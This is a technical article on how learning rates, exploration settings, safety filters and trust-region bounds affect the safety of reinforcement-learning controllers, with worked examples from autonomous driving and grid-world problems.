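# Learning-rate and exploration settings in safety-critical reinforcement learning

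## How a reinforcement-learning controller learns, and what "conservative" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher later. Engineers have used it to race drones, make four-legged robots walk and plan the motion of cars. The learning rate scales each change to the controller, and the amount of exploration determines how often and how far the controller departs from the action that currently looks best. Both are hyperparameters, meaning that a developer chooses them instead of having the algorithm learn them from data. When the controller runs a car or another machine that can hurt people, the natural instinct is to set both low. Whether that is right depends on where the learning happens and on what "conservative" means, since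 engineers use the word for at least five different things.

### The learning loop

For example, a computer might steer a car to keep it in its lane. Ten times a second, the computer receives an observation: the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the lane, and its angle to the road. The computer returns an action, which is one of three steering commands (slightly left, straight on, slightly right). The car moves, and the computer receives a reward, which in this example is 1 minus the car's new distance from the centre in metres. An episode is one drive, and it ends when the car leaves the lane or the time runs out.

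*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes lane keeping as one of the early and relatively simple uses of reinforcement learning. A handful of physical measurements like these is often enough for lane keeping. Overtaking or crossing a junction requires more information, such as the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles and the right-of-way rules.

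The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. Many systems have a second network, the critic, which estimates how much future reward follows from an action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, say 0.9, so later rewards count for less. A car that earned a reward of 1 at every step by staying exactly in the centre for ever would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Some methods learn only a critic and pick whichever action it scores highest. Actor-critic methods learn both the policy and the critic. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) rate actor-critic methods among the most suitable for control that don't need a model of the machine, but add that they need a great deal of data and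 come with no safety guarantees.

### One update in numbers

The critic starts with poor estimates and corrects them after each step. In Q-learning, a standard method that learns only a critic, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in situation s, α is the learning rate, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is the controller's best-scored action in s′. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes one step of real experience.

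Suppose the car is 0.4 metres left of centre and steers right, an action with a critic estimate of 7.0. The car moves to 0.3 metres left of centre and receives a reward of 0.7, and the best action from there has an estimate of 8.0. The updated target for steering right is therefore 0.7 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.9, and the error is 7.9 − 7.0 = 0.9. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 7.09, and a rate of 0.5 raises it to 7.45.

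The next time the car steers right from the same spot, a gust pushes it out to 0.8 metres. It earns 0.2, and the best action from there has an estimate of 4.0, so the new evidence puts the value of steering right at 3.8. The slow learner's estimate drops from 7.09 to 6.76, and the fast learner's from 7.45 to about 5.6. If the gust was a one-off, the fast learner has overreacted and may now prefer a worse steering command. But if the wind continues all day, the slow learner's estimate will stay too high for many more passes.

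Methods that adjust the policy directly also have a learning rate. They use recent drives to estimate which small change in the parameters would raise the expected reward fastest, then move the parameters in that direction by a distance proportional to α. An actor-critic system therefore has at least two learning rates, so "the learning rate" is a slightly imprecise term. A bad update also does more harm in a neural network than the arithmetic above suggests, because the network uses the same parameters in all situations. A correction from a wet left-hand bend also changes the steering on a dry straight, whereas a bad update to a table of estimates spoils only one entry.

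### Three ways to explore

If the car always took the command with the best score, it would never find out that another command was better but had scored low by bad luck. Under the simplest remedy, the epsilon-greedy rule, the controller picks a command at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the preferred one. At ten decisions a second and an epsilon of 0.1, the car makes one random draw per second on average, and two in three of those draws differ from the preferred command. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the effect with a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. Its performance fluctuates strongly during training and sometimes gets worse, which they attribute partly to the random actions.

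A real steering controller outputs an angle, and it usually explores by adding noise to that angle. If the policy calls for 2 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, about two in three commands fall between 1 and 3 degrees. Roughly one in twenty is off by more than 2 degrees, or about one every two seconds at ten commands a second.

An entropy bonus works through the reward instead. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across its choices. For three commands, it is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0.39 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. The training algorithm multiplies the entropy by a fixed number and adds the result to the reward at every step. With a multiplier of 0.2, the evenly spread policy earns about 0.14 more per step than the one that favours a single command, equivalent in this example to driving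 14 centimetres closer to the centre. Li and colleagues name soft actor-critic, which uses such a bonus, as one of the two dominant algorithms in recent work on driving.

A developer can set epsilon or the noise to zero at release. But by then the entropy bonus has influenced which steering the policy prefers, and switching off the random choice does not undo that influence.

### Where the learning happens

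The learning rate and exploration settings cause different harm depending on whether the controller is learning in a simulator, learning on the physical machine, or running a policy it no longer updates.

A crash in a simulator only resets the simulation and uses up computing time. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a highway with one lane closed off by concrete blocks. An epsilon-greedy learner may have to hit the blocks several times before it stops steering into them. Bad settings do harm later, through the policy that training produces. If the learning rate is too high, the policy may still be changing sharply when training stops. Too little exploration can leave a policy with so little training near the edge of the lane that it steers badly when a gust pushes the car there.

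On the road, the same exploratory action is itself dangerous. A controller that learns there is learning online, which means it updates its policy from its own experience while it operates. Researchers have trained a car on a real road in this way (see "Trials on physical vehicles"). The learning rate is also dangerous, because every update makes the car run a new policy that nobody has tested. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, point out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms oscillate during training, so a run that ends well may pass through unsafe policies. Every intermediate behaviour has to be safe when learning takes place on the physical machine, whereas in simulation, they note, only the final behaviour does.

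A very low learning rate doesn't guarantee safety either. In the concrete-block example, suppose the critic values steering right at 7 and the best alternative at 6, while a crash counts as −10 and ends the drive. With a learning rate of 0.1, one crash lowers the estimate for steering right to 5.3, and the car stops choosing it. With a rate of 0.01, that takes seven crashes. All seven can happen without random exploration, because steering right remains the highest-valued action until the seventh crash.

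A frozen policy has parameters that no longer change. The learning rate and exploration settings affect it only through what they did during training, unless random action selection is still switched on. Nageshrao and colleagues describe freezing as the general practice, but say it can fall short because real roads differ from the training environment and because a neural network that only approximates the right values keeps a small probability of choosing an unsafe action even after training has converged. They propose collecting such cases from cars in use and retraining on them. If the retraining happens between releases, each car runs a fixed policy while the fleet continues to learn, so whether the policy is frozen depends on how the term is defined.

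### Five things called conservative

"Conservative" can mean making small updates, using a low learning rate and sometimes an explicit limit on how far the policy may move at once. This conflicts with the aim of taking few random actions, because a lower learning rate requires more updates. Closing 90% of the gap between an estimate and a fixed target takes 22 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 and 230 at 0.01. If the car must pass through the situation again for each update, with epsilon at 0.1, it chooses an action at random about 23 times at the lower learning rate, compared with about twice at the higher one.

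Limiting random action, with a low epsilon or little steering noise, makes each training drive calmer. This becomes a problem if the developer then freezes the policy, which stops it learning. A car that has rarely strayed from the centre has little experience of getting back to it, so its policy has the most left to learn.

With *pessimistic value estimates*, the critic deliberately lowers the value of actions on which it has little evidence. This approach is common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded drives and never explores. One well-known method is Conservative Q-Learning, which Li and colleagues place among those that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recordings come from careful drivers who seldom made sharp corrections, the critic gives such corrections low values, and the policy steers gently even when the car is drifting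 out. A safety filter with a wide margin then has to take over far more often than it would for a policy that corrected itself.

"Conservative" can mean that the controller has a restrictive safety filter, a component outside the learner that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones before the car executes them. Li and colleagues call such hard constraints safer than penalties in the training objective, but also more conservative. A stricter filter lets the learner try fewer alternatives. If it blocks half of the random steering commands, a developer has to double epsilon to have the same number of alternatives tried. A strict filter can also cause delays when the car is in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) considers a car turning at a junction without signs. Insisting on a wide gap causes a negligible delay in sparse traffic,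 but in dense traffic the car may have to wait for an unacceptable time.

*No learning after release.* Freezing the policy at release keeps the car on the policy that passed the tests, but it conflicts with keeping updates small. As tyres wear and road markings fade, a car that learned online would adjust its steering gradually, whereas a frozen policy stays the same until the next release makes months of corrections in one large change.

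So a developer who reports "conservative settings" has said little about the design. The term can describe a low learning rate combined with a high epsilon and a strict filter, or a policy that was trained quickly and will never be updated again.

### The positions

Some of the disagreement over how to set the learning rate and exploration is only apparent, because people have different situations in mind. The case for caution by default is strongest where the machine itself does the learning. Papini and colleagues require each new policy to perform no worse than the last, so if the first policy is safe, the later ones are too. They do this by adjusting the step size (the learning rate) together with the batch size (the number of trial runs in each update) as training proceeds. Their guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a safe starting policy and a reward that accounts for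 every danger, and a developer may not have these. A reward of 1 minus the distance from the centre, for example, does not account for pedestrians. They also do not address how the controller should explore, so their argument supports caution about the learning rate much more than caution about epsilon.

Others would explore boldly in simulation and then freeze the learned policy. Schoellig and colleagues describe training in simulation and then moving the policy to the hardware as a common approach in robotics. The simulator is the only place where a car can learn what a skid is like without endangering anyone, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the road. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) notes that policies trained in simulation often perform worse and become less safe in the real world, and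 it proposes keeping the policy's level of risk adjustable after release. A more common remedy is domain randomization, in which the developer varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can cope with a range of conditions. Schoellig and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict how much this robustness will reduce performance.

Other researchers put the protection outside the learner, in a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, so that the settings matter less. At Ford, Nageshrao and colleagues check each manoeuvre against simple rules of the road, both during training and in use. At Honda, Isele and colleagues predict where the other cars will be, rule out actions that could lead to a collision, and let the learner explore freely among the rest. With a good filter, epsilon mainly affects how fast the car learns. In a cart example from Schoellig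 and colleagues, the learner with a filter stayed within its position limits and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the learner without one. But the Honda method assumes that other drivers behave roughly as predicted and are not trying to cause a crash, and the Ford check can substitute a safe action only if one exists. A filter also can't repair a policy that a bad learning rate has ruined, and a car that is overruled at every bend may be safe but would be unpleasant to ride in.

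The remaining view is that neither setting should always be raised or always lowered, and that developers should tune the two together. The best argument for this view is that the settings interact. The random error in an average over 100 independent drives is a tenth of the error in a single drive, so a learning rate that would be far too high after one drive may be too low after a hundred. The method of Papini and colleagues depends on this link between step size and batch size, although they use it to make learning more cautious. The drawback of joint tuning is that each combination of settings needs several training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), since a single run may do well by luck. That many runs are practical in a simulator but hardly ever on a road, so joint tuning inherits the simulator's errors.

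## Theory of the learning rate: when smaller updates are safer and when they are not

Testing any learning rate on a road puts someone at risk, so it would help to know in advance which rates are safe. Developers can calculate this exactly for one parameter with a fixed target, but for a neural network that steers a car, mathematical guarantees cover only steps much smaller than those used in practice.

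### The limit for a single parameter

Suppose a controller has one parameter, and its error e is its distance from the best value. Training tries to reduce a loss of ½he², where the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best value. The slope of the loss is he, and each update moves the parameter against the slope by α times that amount:

e ← e − αhe = (1 − αh)e

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − αh. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so α must lie between 0 and 2/h. With h = 10, the limit is 0.2. A rate of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.5, so the error halves with every update. At 0.19 the factor is −0.9, so the parameter overshoots the target but ends up 10% closer to it. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, so each overshoot is larger than the last, and after fifty updates the error is 117 times its initial size.

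In this case, a lower rate only makes learning slower. But a developer rarely knows the curvature h, and in a car it changes with speed. Over one second, a given steering error pushes a car about four times as far sideways at twice the speed. If the loss is the square of that distance, h is sixteen times larger and the highest stable rate is sixteen times lower. A network also has many parameters, and the curvature differs between directions. The highest curvature limits the rate, and the lowest determines how long learning takes. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a rate of 0.05 halves the error in the first direction at every update but needs about 460 updates to remove 90% of the error in the second.

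### Noise and drift

Real feedback is noisy, and a constant rate keeps reacting to the noise for ever. The usual remedy is to lower the rate as training proceeds. The Robbins-Monro conditions, named after two statisticians who published them in 1951, state how fast it may fall. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can reach the target from any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out:

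Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

A rate of 1/t at step t meets both conditions. A rate of 1/t² falls too fast because the rates add up to only about 1.64, so the learner can stall before it reaches the solution. A constant rate doesn't meet the second condition.

These conditions assume a fixed target. With h = 1, a rate of 1/t makes the estimate the average of all measurements so far, which estimates a fixed target well but lags behind a moving one. If the target moves 0.01 units per step in one direction, it has moved 10 units after 1,000 steps, and the average is about 5 units behind.

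A constant rate can follow a moving target. Suppose the car is estimating the steering correction for a crosswind that strengthens steadily. The correction it needs grows by 0.01 per step, and each measurement of it has a random error n with a variance of 1. If e is the estimate minus the true value, then

e(next) = (1 − α)e + αn − 0.01

The average error m settles where m = (1 − α)m − 0.01, which gives m = −0.01/α. This is the lag. The variance v settles where v = (1 − α)²v + α², which gives v = α/(2 − α). The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

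α/(2 − α) + 0.0001/α²

| Learning rate | Noise term | Lag term | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| 0.07 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0004 | 0.334 |

The lowest rate in the table is by far the worst, and the best rate is close to 0.07. A frozen policy has a learning rate of zero, so it has no noise term, but its error grows by 0.01 at every step until the next release.

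The result depends on the wind strengthening steadily. If the required correction instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the lag term becomes 0.0001/(α(2 − α)). A rate of 0.01 then gives an error of 0.010, compared with 0.053 for a rate of 0.1, but lowering the rate to 0.001 raises the error to 0.05. A developer therefore can't choose a cautious rate for online learning without some idea of how conditions on the road change.

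### Small changes in parameters, large changes in behaviour

The size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how it will affect the car's behavior, and therefore its passengers. If a critic scores "slightly left" at 7.00 and "slightly right" at 6.99, changing one score by 0.02 can reverse the steering command.

Random noise in a policy's steering makes the policy change more smoothly, to a degree that depends on the amount of noise. The change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with nothing in common. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, moving the average steering angle by 1 degree gives a distance of 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, the same move gives a distance of practically 1. Pirotta,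 Restelli and Bascetta (2013) prove in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* that, for this kind of policy, the change is at most proportional to the learning rate divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Reducing exploration without lowering the learning rate may therefore make each update change the policy more.

A large change in behaviour is risky because the critic learned its values from situations reached under the old policy. *Safe Policy Iteration* points out that values learned under one policy are a good guide to another only if the two lead to similar situations. A car that starts cutting corners soon reaches parts of the lane that its critic's training data barely covered.

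### Guarantees for each update

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, limit the change in the policy itself. Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds a candidate policy that usually chooses better actions than the old one. At each decision, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Papini and colleagues compare α to a learning rate.

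Let A be the candidate's average advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than the old policy's in the situations that the old policy visits. Kakade and Langford scale all values to lie between 0 and the maximum reward R. The gain is then at least αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²R/(1 − γ)², where the second term allows for the unfamiliar situations that the candidate may lead to. This is largest at

α = (1 − γ)A / 4R

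and the guaranteed gain there is A²/8R. With R = 1, an advantage of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, α is 0.00025. The candidate makes one decision in 4,000, or about one every seven minutes at ten decisions a second, and performance rises by at least 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to the candidate completely carries no guarantee at all: at α = 1, the sharper form of the bound that Kakade and Langford prove can't be positive for any discount factor above 0.5.

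Few developers use mixtures of policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses actions with some randomness, including neural networks:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γε/(1 − γ)²] D²

Here η is the true expected reward, and L is a prediction of it that assumes the car will visit the same situations as before. D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any situation, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. L correctly values the first decision on which the two policies differ but ignores the effect of later ones, so the error comes from drives on which they differ at least twice. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which can contain thousands of pairs of differing decisions, and this is why 1 − γ is squared.

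At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty constant is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or 39,600ε. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the policy change of (1 − γ)/8γ, or 0.0013, which is about one decision in 800. A more generous calculation compares the largest possible gain in L, 2εD/(1 − γ), with the penalty, but still allows a D of only 0.005. An improved version of the bound, given in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a 2 in place of the 4, but a factor of two makes little difference here. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would cut the original constant to 360ε, but the car would then look only about one second ahead.

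Schulman and colleagues write that with the theoretical penalty "the step sizes would be very small". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a cap on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two policies differ. For two steering policies with the same noise σ whose average angles are x degrees apart, the KL divergence equals x²/(2σ²). All their experiments used a cap of 0.01. With 1 degree of noise, that permits a shift of 0.14 degrees and a total variation distance of 0.056, about 45 times the limit in *Fibration Policy Optimization*. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that a cap is preferable because no single penalty works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

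TRPO also departs from the theory in a way that matters more for safety, because the proof limits the policy's change in every situation while the algorithm limits only the average change. An update could leave the steering unchanged in 99 situations out of 100, shift it by 1.4 degrees in the last one, which might be at the edge of the lane, and still meet the cap of 0.01. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) partly closes this gap by proving a bound based on the average change, which limits how far TRPO's expected reward can fall in one update. But expected reward is an average over drives, so the bound doesn't guarantee safe behavior in a rare situation.

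*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) adds a separate limit on constraint cost, a measure of unsafe events such as the number of steps spent outside the lane. Each update must stay within the cap on policy change and keep the predicted cost under the limit. Since the prediction can be wrong, the true cost may exceed the limit, by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

in the form that *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) restates. Here δ is the cap and ε is now the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any situation. With a cap of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the excess can reach 1,400ε. If each step outside the lane costs 1, a car that never returns to its lane accumulates a discounted total of only 100. So for any ε above about 0.07, the guarantee permits a car that is always outside its lane. To hold the excess to 1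 when ε is 1, a developer would have to lower the cap from 0.01 to about 0.000000005. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) has a newer bound for a related method with the same dependence on the discount factor, and it also leaves out the error that comes from estimating costs from a limited number of drives.

The bounds describe a worst case that may never occur, so they don't show that the algorithms behave badly. But a developer who uses a cap of 0.01 can't cite the proof as evidence that the car is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) describes its own driving method as only approximately safe. Wen and colleagues note that a small enough learning rate guarantees steady improvement in the training objective, but makes learning slow and doesn't make the policy safe during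 training. Their method builds on constrained policy optimization, in which approximation errors can still produce an unsafe update. The standard response is a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. Wen and colleagues object that the high cost may come from a dangerous situation rather than a bad policy, in which case the recovery step only slows learning. They have several cars learn in parallel in simulation, and take the recovery step only if none of the cars has collected usable data.

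Pirotta and colleagues keep the ordinary learning rate and calculate the largest guaranteed gain at each update. For a policy with steering noise σ, their simplified formula is

α = (1 − γ)³ √(2π) σ³ ‖g‖₂² / ( [γ√(2π) σ + 2(1 − γ)W] R M² ‖g‖₁² )

where g is the gradient, W is the width of the range of possible actions, R is the maximum reward and M is the largest value of any input to the policy. The two norms cancel when the policy has a single parameter. With R and M both 1, a steering range of 20 degrees and a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 1 degree gives a rate of about 0.0000009. Noise of 0.1 degrees gives one about 225 times lower. A calmer controller therefore has to learn much more slowly if it wants the guarantee.

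That calculation assumes an exact gradient. When the gradient is estimated from a sample of drives, Pirotta and colleagues subtract the possible error from the expected gain and add it to the penalty. If the possible error is larger than the estimated gradient, the safe step is zero. Suppose each drive has 100 decisions and a total reward of at most 100, with 1 degree of noise and the other values as before. By their formula for REINFORCE, the oldest estimator of this type, about 80,000 drives are enough to estimate the gradient to within 10 with 95% confidence. A better estimator cuts that to about 21,000. Halving the noise quadruples both figures. These are cautious estimates, but even a tenth as many drives would be impractical to collect on a real road for one update.

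### When no learning rate is low enough

Lowering the learning rate does not prevent every failure. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, in which a policy at first spends 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second. As it learns to stay in the first, it visits the second less often and so learns less about it. The share of time in the second state falls as low as one part in ten million, and the policy barely improves for a long period. The calculation assumes an infinitesimally small learning rate, so overshooting can't be the cause.

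Divergence is a more serious failure. It can arise when a critic combines three common features. With *bootstrapping*, the critic learns from its own estimate of the next situation's value, as in the Q-learning update. With *function approximation*, all situations share the same parameters. *Off-policy data*, such as recordings of human drivers, comes from a policy other than the one whose value the critic is learning.

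A standard textbook example needs only one parameter, w. The critic values a car near the centre of the lane at w and a car near the edge at 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. The recordings show the car drifting from the centre to the edge but not what happened next. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the centre is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, and the update is

w ← w + α(1.98w − w) = (1 + 0.98α)w

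Every update increases w, because raising the value of the centre raises the value of the edge by twice as much. At a rate of 0.1, w grows tenfold in 25 updates, and at 0.001 the same growth takes about 2,350. In the notation of the one-parameter example, the curvature is −0.98, so no positive learning rate is stable. The lower rate only slows the divergence, which may still be useful if an engineer is watching and can stop the run.

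The fix is to change the data or the method. Suppose the recordings also show that the drive ended safely at the edge, with no further reward. The target there is 0, and each such update changes w by −4αw. One of these for every four updates at the centre is enough to make w shrink if the learning rate is low. Using the observed total reward as the target instead of the critic's estimate also works, as does storing the value of each situation in a separate table entry. The popular technique of computing targets from an older copy of the critic, refreshed occasionally, fails in this example because w can nearly double between refreshes.

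The example is designed to fail, and real systems such as soft actor-critic often combine all three features without trouble. But *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that function approximation can cause divergence and oscillation even with unlimited data, because errors in the critic corrupt the policy updates. It adds that conservative policy iteration has lacked a version that keeps its step-by-step guarantee under function approximation.

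### Steps that shrink near the safety limit

A fixed cap limits the step equally whether a car is in the middle of its safe range or about to leave it. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tie the step to the remaining margin. They developed the method for language models, where people judge whether answers are helpful and harmless, and have not applied it to vehicles.

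Their objective is the reward plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each safety margin. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back. A separate rule prevents one large step from jumping over the boundary. The parameters may move by at most

margin / ( √(K × margin) + 2b )

where b is an upper estimate of how fast the margin changes in the direction of the update, and K limits how much that rate itself can change. With K and b both at 0.5, a margin of 0.4 allows a move of 0.28, and a margin of 0.004 allows one of 0.0038. No single update can then use up more than half of the margin. Chen and colleagues calculate the step from a deliberately low estimate of the margin, so noisy feedback also makes the steps smaller.

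The method provably keeps every policy it runs within the limits with high probability, including the slightly altered policies it uses to estimate the gradient. The proof requires a starting policy that is already safe by a known margin. It also assumes that, near any limit, some change of parameters moves the policy away from all the limits it is close to at once. A car between a lorry and a kerb may have no such change, since steering away from one brings it closer to the other. The limits apply to averages over many runs, so a policy can satisfy them and still crash on a particular drive.

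In an artificial problem with six situations and three actions, the method never broke a limit in ten runs of 2,000 updates. A second method, which uses an adjustable penalty for violations (see "Simulator experiments on how fast the safety penalty adapts"), broke a limit in about two-thirds of its updates. However, it finished closer to the best possible reward, with a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.58 for the first method. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned eight parameters of a language model with simulated human judgments.

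These experiments don't test the guarantee with the K that the theory requires. In the artificial problem, Chen and colleagues set K to 0.5, five times the largest value they measured. The theoretical K is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 44 at their discount factor of 0.85 and 10,000 at 0.99. With a K of 10,000 and the same b, a margin of 0.4 would allow a move of at most 0.006 instead of 0.28.

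## Theory of exploration: what it costs and why it cannot simply be removed

Exploration can't simply be set to zero, because a controller that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't learn that another one is better. But random actions are dangerous on a road. Several methods provably keep exploration within safety limits, although each relies on knowledge that must be supplied before the controller starts.

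### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard textbook example of the losses that random actions cause. A learner crosses a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time in any of four directions. In the version that Weatherwax (2007) programmed in *LEARN_CW_Script*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, and ten cells of cliff lie between the start and the goal. The learner loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, and a route one row further up takes 15.

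With an epsilon of 0.1, the learner picks a random direction on one move in ten. One direction in four leads over the edge, so each move along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten such moves, the chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. That works out at 0.29 falls per completed crossing, so the edge route costs about 42 points on average. One row further up, a fall takes two random downward moves in succession, and the chance over the whole crossing is only about 0.6%. The detour costs about 16 points. (Both figures leave out small costs that the two routes share.)

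Q-learning nevertheless learns the edge route. Its target for each update includes the value of the best next action, max Q(s′, a′), even when the learner then does something else. A related method, SARSA, uses the value of the action that the learner actually takes next, random or not. Take a cell on the edge, eight moves from the goal. The best action there is worth −8, moving left or up is worth −10, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113 (the fall plus a fresh crossing). Q-learning values the cell at −8. SARSA's average target is

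0.925 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−113) = −10.7

SARSA's value estimate for a single edge cell is therefore 2.7 points lower, which is already more than the 2 points lost by taking the detour. SARSA learns a route through the upper part of the grid and falls far less often during training.

SARSA learns a route away from the edge only because some of its actions are random. Once epsilon drops below about 0.8%, the expected penalty from falling is smaller than the penalty for the detour, and the route along the edge becomes better for SARSA too. If the developer gradually reduces epsilon to zero, both methods end up on that route. So less exploration during training can produce a policy that passes closer to danger.

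In the grid, travelling close to the edge does no harm once the developer freezes the policy and switches off the random actions, because nothing else can push the learner over. A car can still be pushed off course by gusts. If the simulator includes gusts, SARSA and Q-learning both learn to leave room for them. If it doesn't, SARSA's margin may protect the car by accident, and a developer who lowers epsilon as a precaution removes that margin.

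### Random commands on a road

Suppose a car chooses 1% of its commands at random (an epsilon of 0.01). At ten commands a second, that is 360 random commands an hour. If one in 10,000 of these puts the car in a position it can't recover from, it will fail about once every 28 hours. To get down to one failure in a million hours by lowering epsilon alone, the developer would have to allow only one random command every 100 hours, and the car would then learn almost nothing from exploring.

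The calculation assumes that the random commands are independent and equally dangerous, but neither assumption holds in real driving. One wrong steering command that lasts a tenth of a second barely moves a car, but several in a row can take it out of its lane. If the commands are independent, three random ones in a row occur about once every 28 hours. Noise that persists from one command to the next makes such runs far more common. One command can also make the next more dangerous, because a car that has just moved closer to the kerb has less room for another mistake.

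The danger of a random command varies even more. For example, the road might be empty 99% of the time, when one random command in a million is unrecoverable, and the car might be next to a cyclist the other 1%, when one in 100 is. The average is still about one in 10,000, so the failure rate is unchanged, but 99% of the failures would happen next to cyclists. Switching off random commands there would cut the failure rate a hundredfold, to 0.00036 an hour, but the car would then never explore how to pass a cyclist, which is one of the things it most needs to learn.

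### What a controller never tries

Suppose a car can yield early or late at a junction. Yielding early scores 7 on average and yielding late scores 6. The first time the car yields early, an impatient driver behind it causes trouble and the score is only 3. If the car keeps a separate estimate for each option and never explores, it will yield late from then on. Neither more driving nor a different learning rate will correct the mistake, because the car never again updates its estimate for yielding early.

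The usual measure of this loss is regret, which *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) defines as the difference between the reward a learner collects and what it could have collected by always choosing the best option. The car that never yields early loses 1 point per junction, so its regret after 1,000 junctions is about 1,000. With a fixed epsilon of 0.1, a car that has learned which option is better still picks the worse one at 5% of junctions, which adds about 50 to its regret every 1,000 junctions. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to the number of junctions. A good algorithm explores less as it becomes more certain. If its regret grows with the square root of the number of junctions, that regret is about 32 after 1,000 junctions and 1,000 after a million.

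Regret is a poor measure of safety because it measures only lost reward. If a crash loses 100 points and choosing the worse option at a junction loses one, a crash adds as much regret as 100 worse choices. An algorithm can have low regret over a million junctions even if it crashed several times in the first thousand.

Coverage is the extent to which the learner's data include the situations and actions it needs to know about. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. For a self-driving car, such coverage of rare dangers takes a lot of driving. If a child runs out between parked cars once in 10,000 drives, and the car has four possible actions and an epsilon of 0.01, it tries a given non-preferred action in that situation about once in 4 million drives.

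Random commands are also a bad way to try some manoeuvres. To find out what happens when it brakes a second later than usual, the car has to choose not to brake ten times in a row. With three possible commands and an epsilon of 0.1, the chance of drawing a particular non-preferred command ten times in a row is about 2 in 10¹⁵. The car needs a way to commit to the whole manoeuvre. The amount and timing of noise also affect what a policy learns (see "Simulator experiments on exploration and safety filters"), and researchers have used noise on a real car (see "Trials on physical vehicles").

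Learning from recorded driving still depends on exploration, in this case by the recorded drivers. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a learner can improve on the policy that produced its data only if that policy explored enough. If careful drivers always brake early, a controller trained on their recordings has no examples of late braking to learn from, and it may need to brake late when a lorry pulls out suddenly.

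*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes the same trade-off for a learner that starts from a safe policy and adds noise to it. Without noise, the helicopter in the paper's example never crashes but also never finds a better way to fly. With a high rate of random actions, it may crash constantly.

### Exploring where there is a way back

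Many proofs about exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any situation to any other. A learner can then afford to try everything, since it can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. Their remedy is to allow only policies that keep a way back open:

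P(π reaches home from S) ≥ δ

Here S is the situation at a random moment when someone recalls the vehicle, π is a policy for returning, and δ is the safety level the developer chooses. The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how its environment works.

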